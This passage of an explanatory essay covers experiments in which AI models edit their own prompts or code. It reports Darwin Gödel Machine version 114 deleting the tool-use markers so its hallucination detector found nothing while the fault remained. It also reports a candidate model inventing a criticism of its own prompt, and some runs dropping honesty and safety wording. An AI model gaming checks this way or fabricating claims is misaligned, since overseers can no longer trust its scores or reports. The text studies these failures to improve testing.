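| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 2.8 |

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction, but the instruction also mattered. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs when told they could do as they liked, and in only 7 of 18 when told to improve themselves. Grok-4 always stopped when it could do as it liked and never stopped when told to improve itself.

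The evidence is mixed on whether careful testing helps a model recognize when to stop modifying itself. The two Claude models tested the most and always stopped, but Grok-4 never stopped, even though it reused 37 test questions from one version to the next, far more than any other model. When a model does stop, this shows only that it found nothing worth changing in its own tests.

Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's improvement runs to see whether it would stop, and it reached version 101 without stopping. The prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words, but typically about 30 per cent of its distinct words were new in each version. Version 50, which GPT-4o described as a "remarkable evolution", kept the same eight sections and replaced words such as "Adaptive" with "Dynamic". Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result a genuine step forward.

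The values stated in the prompts were fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs, and no model wrote a prompt in favour of deception or seeking power. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty at some point. Stroganov measured only what the prompts said and did not test whether models using them behaved honestly.

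The attempts to become happier had a side effect much like the distractible agent's. Averaged across models, 99 per cent of prompts mentioned the user when the models tried to improve themselves, compared with 31 per cent when they tried to make themselves happier. One of Claude Sonnet's runs ended with the whole prompt reduced to "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The run's own tests showed no loss of ability. Nobody measured whether the happier versions paid less attention to users. They may have paid just as much, because a model's earlier training still affects how it treats people when its prompt doesn't mention them.

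The tests that the models wrote for themselves would often have missed such a change. While trying to improve, GPT-4o held 531 test conversations, of which 78 per cent were routine requests for help and almost none involved a crisis such as an emergency or self-harm. Crises made up 19 per cent of GPT-5.1's test conversations, but no more than 4 per cent of any other model's. A model that had become cold towards distressed people could have passed nearly all of these tests.

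Asking the new version about itself was not a reliable substitute for testing it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 asked a candidate version what it would change about its own prompt. The candidate replied that the word "sycophancy" appeared too often. Opus checked and found that the word wasn't in the prompt, and the candidate admitted it had made the criticism up.

### Did the edits help?

Stroganov also tested whether adopted edits changed the models' answers. For each edit sampled from the improvement runs, the model answered one of its own test questions with the old prompt and again with the new one. The model, using its old prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and a verdict counted only if both judgments agreed. Gemini was no longer available, which left 76 comparisons across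 five models.

Each run starts without a prompt, so its first edit tests whether writing any prompt helps. Separating that edit from the later ones makes the results clearer.

| | New version better | Old version better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edit, all models | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Later edits: Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Later edits: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Later edits: Grok-4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
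| Later edits: GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Later edits: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Later edits, all models | 9 | 11 | 40 |

In edits after the first, the new version won 9 comparisons and lost 11, so there is no sign that continued editing helped overall. The Claude models did well mainly because of their first edits, which won 9 of 12 comparisons, and they made few later edits to judge. Stroganov discloses that Claude helped him write the paper, as a possible source of bias.

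GPT-5.1 may have made itself worse. Counting first edits, its new version lost eight comparisons and won three, and the judge repeatedly preferred the older version's shorter, more concrete answers. But if the two versions were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 23 per cent of the time.

Stroganov concludes that GPT-4o's edits made no detectable difference, because when GPT-4o judged the answers, its verdict changed with their order in all 20 comparisons. A judge guessing at random would give the same verdict in both orders about half the time, so the chance of it reversing all 20 verdicts is about one in a million. GPT-4o must therefore have favoured whichever answer was in a particular position, and a bias that strong could also hide real differences. Stroganov's second judge was the same model without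 a prompt, and a different model would have been a better check.

The models took even less account of chance in their own tests. A language model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which models explained or evaluated their attempts to improve, and found none in which a model considered whether an apparent gain might be luck. The models also didn't repeat any tests to check.

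Repeating tests would have helped a good deal. Suppose an edit makes no difference, so the new version's answer looks better half the time. A model that relies on one comparison will adopt half of such edits on average. If it makes 20 comparisons and requires at least 15 wins, it will adopt a useless edit only 2 per cent of the time. The stricter rule also rejects good edits. An edit that produces the better answer 70 per cent of the time would pass only 42 per cent of the time, so the model would need more comparisons to recognise it reliably.

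### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In coding, a program can check whether a repair works, which is a firmer test than a model's opinion of its own answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used such tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, in place of the proofs that the original Gödel machine requires. They started with a simple coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent could rewrite its own code, including its tools and working methods, but not the model's weights.

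In each of 80 rounds, the system chooses an existing version of itself, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen version reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full version of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agent had given itself more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

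The Polyglot results also illustrate the optimizer's curse. During the run, Zhang and colleagues scored versions on at most 50 tasks, and the best one solved 38 per cent of them. On the full benchmark it solved 30.7 per cent, while the original agent's score barely changed, from 14.0 to 14.2, so more than two-thirds of the apparent gain remained. A seven-point difference could be chance for a single version tested on 50 tasks, but a fall was to be expected for a version picked as the best of dozens.

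Zhang and colleagues also tested the improved agents in settings not used in their development. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent. The improvements therefore carried over to another test and another model, although all of these tests were about coding.

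Keeping the weaker versions was useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have cut off that line of development. When the researchers made the system always build on its latest working version, it did worse, because one bad edit made later improvements harder. It also did worse when the original agent wrote all the modifications, because progress slowed early. This suggests that the agents got better at improving themselves as well as at the tasks.

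In a separate experiment, the system tried to fix a fault in the agent. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote results for software tests it had never run. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. The researchers hid the detection program from the agent and told it not to change the markers.

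One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing the fault. Another, version 114, got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, so the detector had nothing to find, but the fault remained. Choosing the version with the highest score would therefore have meant choosing one that still had the fault. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't hide the detection program.

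Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the main experiments, where the agents worked in isolated environments with time limits. But the tests measured only coding, and the researchers acknowledge that if tests leave out properties such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make an agent's goals drift further from its designers' with each generation.

### What testing each version catches and misses

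Tests most easily detect large, immediate losses of ability. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, ten tasks were enough to exclude versions that could no longer edit code and so could not have repaired themselves.

Small losses are hard to detect. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks, and each edit lowers its true success rate by one percentage point. If two versions each attempt 60 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about nine points, so a one-point loss is too small to detect. The agent would need about 20,000 tasks per version for one point to equal two standard errors. But after 20 edits it has lost 20 points, which it could probably detect by comparing itself with the original on 60 tasks. It should therefore test each version against an early version as well as the previous one.

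A test that catches most harmful edits can still let one through if the agent edits itself often enough. Suppose 10 per cent of proposed edits do some serious harm and the test catches 80 per cent of them. Each proposal then has a 2 per cent chance of being harmful and getting through. Over 50 proposals, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

If the test catches 95 per cent, the chance falls to 22 per cent. These figures assume that the edits are independent. If an early mistake weakens the tests or the agent's judgement, later mistakes will get through more easily. Saved copies help only once somebody notices a problem.

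Tests for a list of known problems miss, almost by definition, any kind of problem not on the list. An open comparison is more likely to catch one. The judge in Stroganov's comparisons only had to decide which answer served the request better, so it could have preferred a kinder answer even if nobody had thought to measure kindness. However, the questions came from the models' own tests, which rarely involved anyone in distress.

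An agent could instead take its questions from the messages it normally receives. These would include situations it hadn't thought of, though rare ones would need a large sample. The edited agent also shouldn't be the judge, because it might not recognise the loss.

A test is also unreliable if the agent can alter something the test depends on. Version 114 never saw the detection program but could still defeat the program, because the markers were in code that the agent was allowed to edit. Zhang and colleagues had prevented the agent from changing how the system chose which versions to build on, and they could have protected the markers in the same way.
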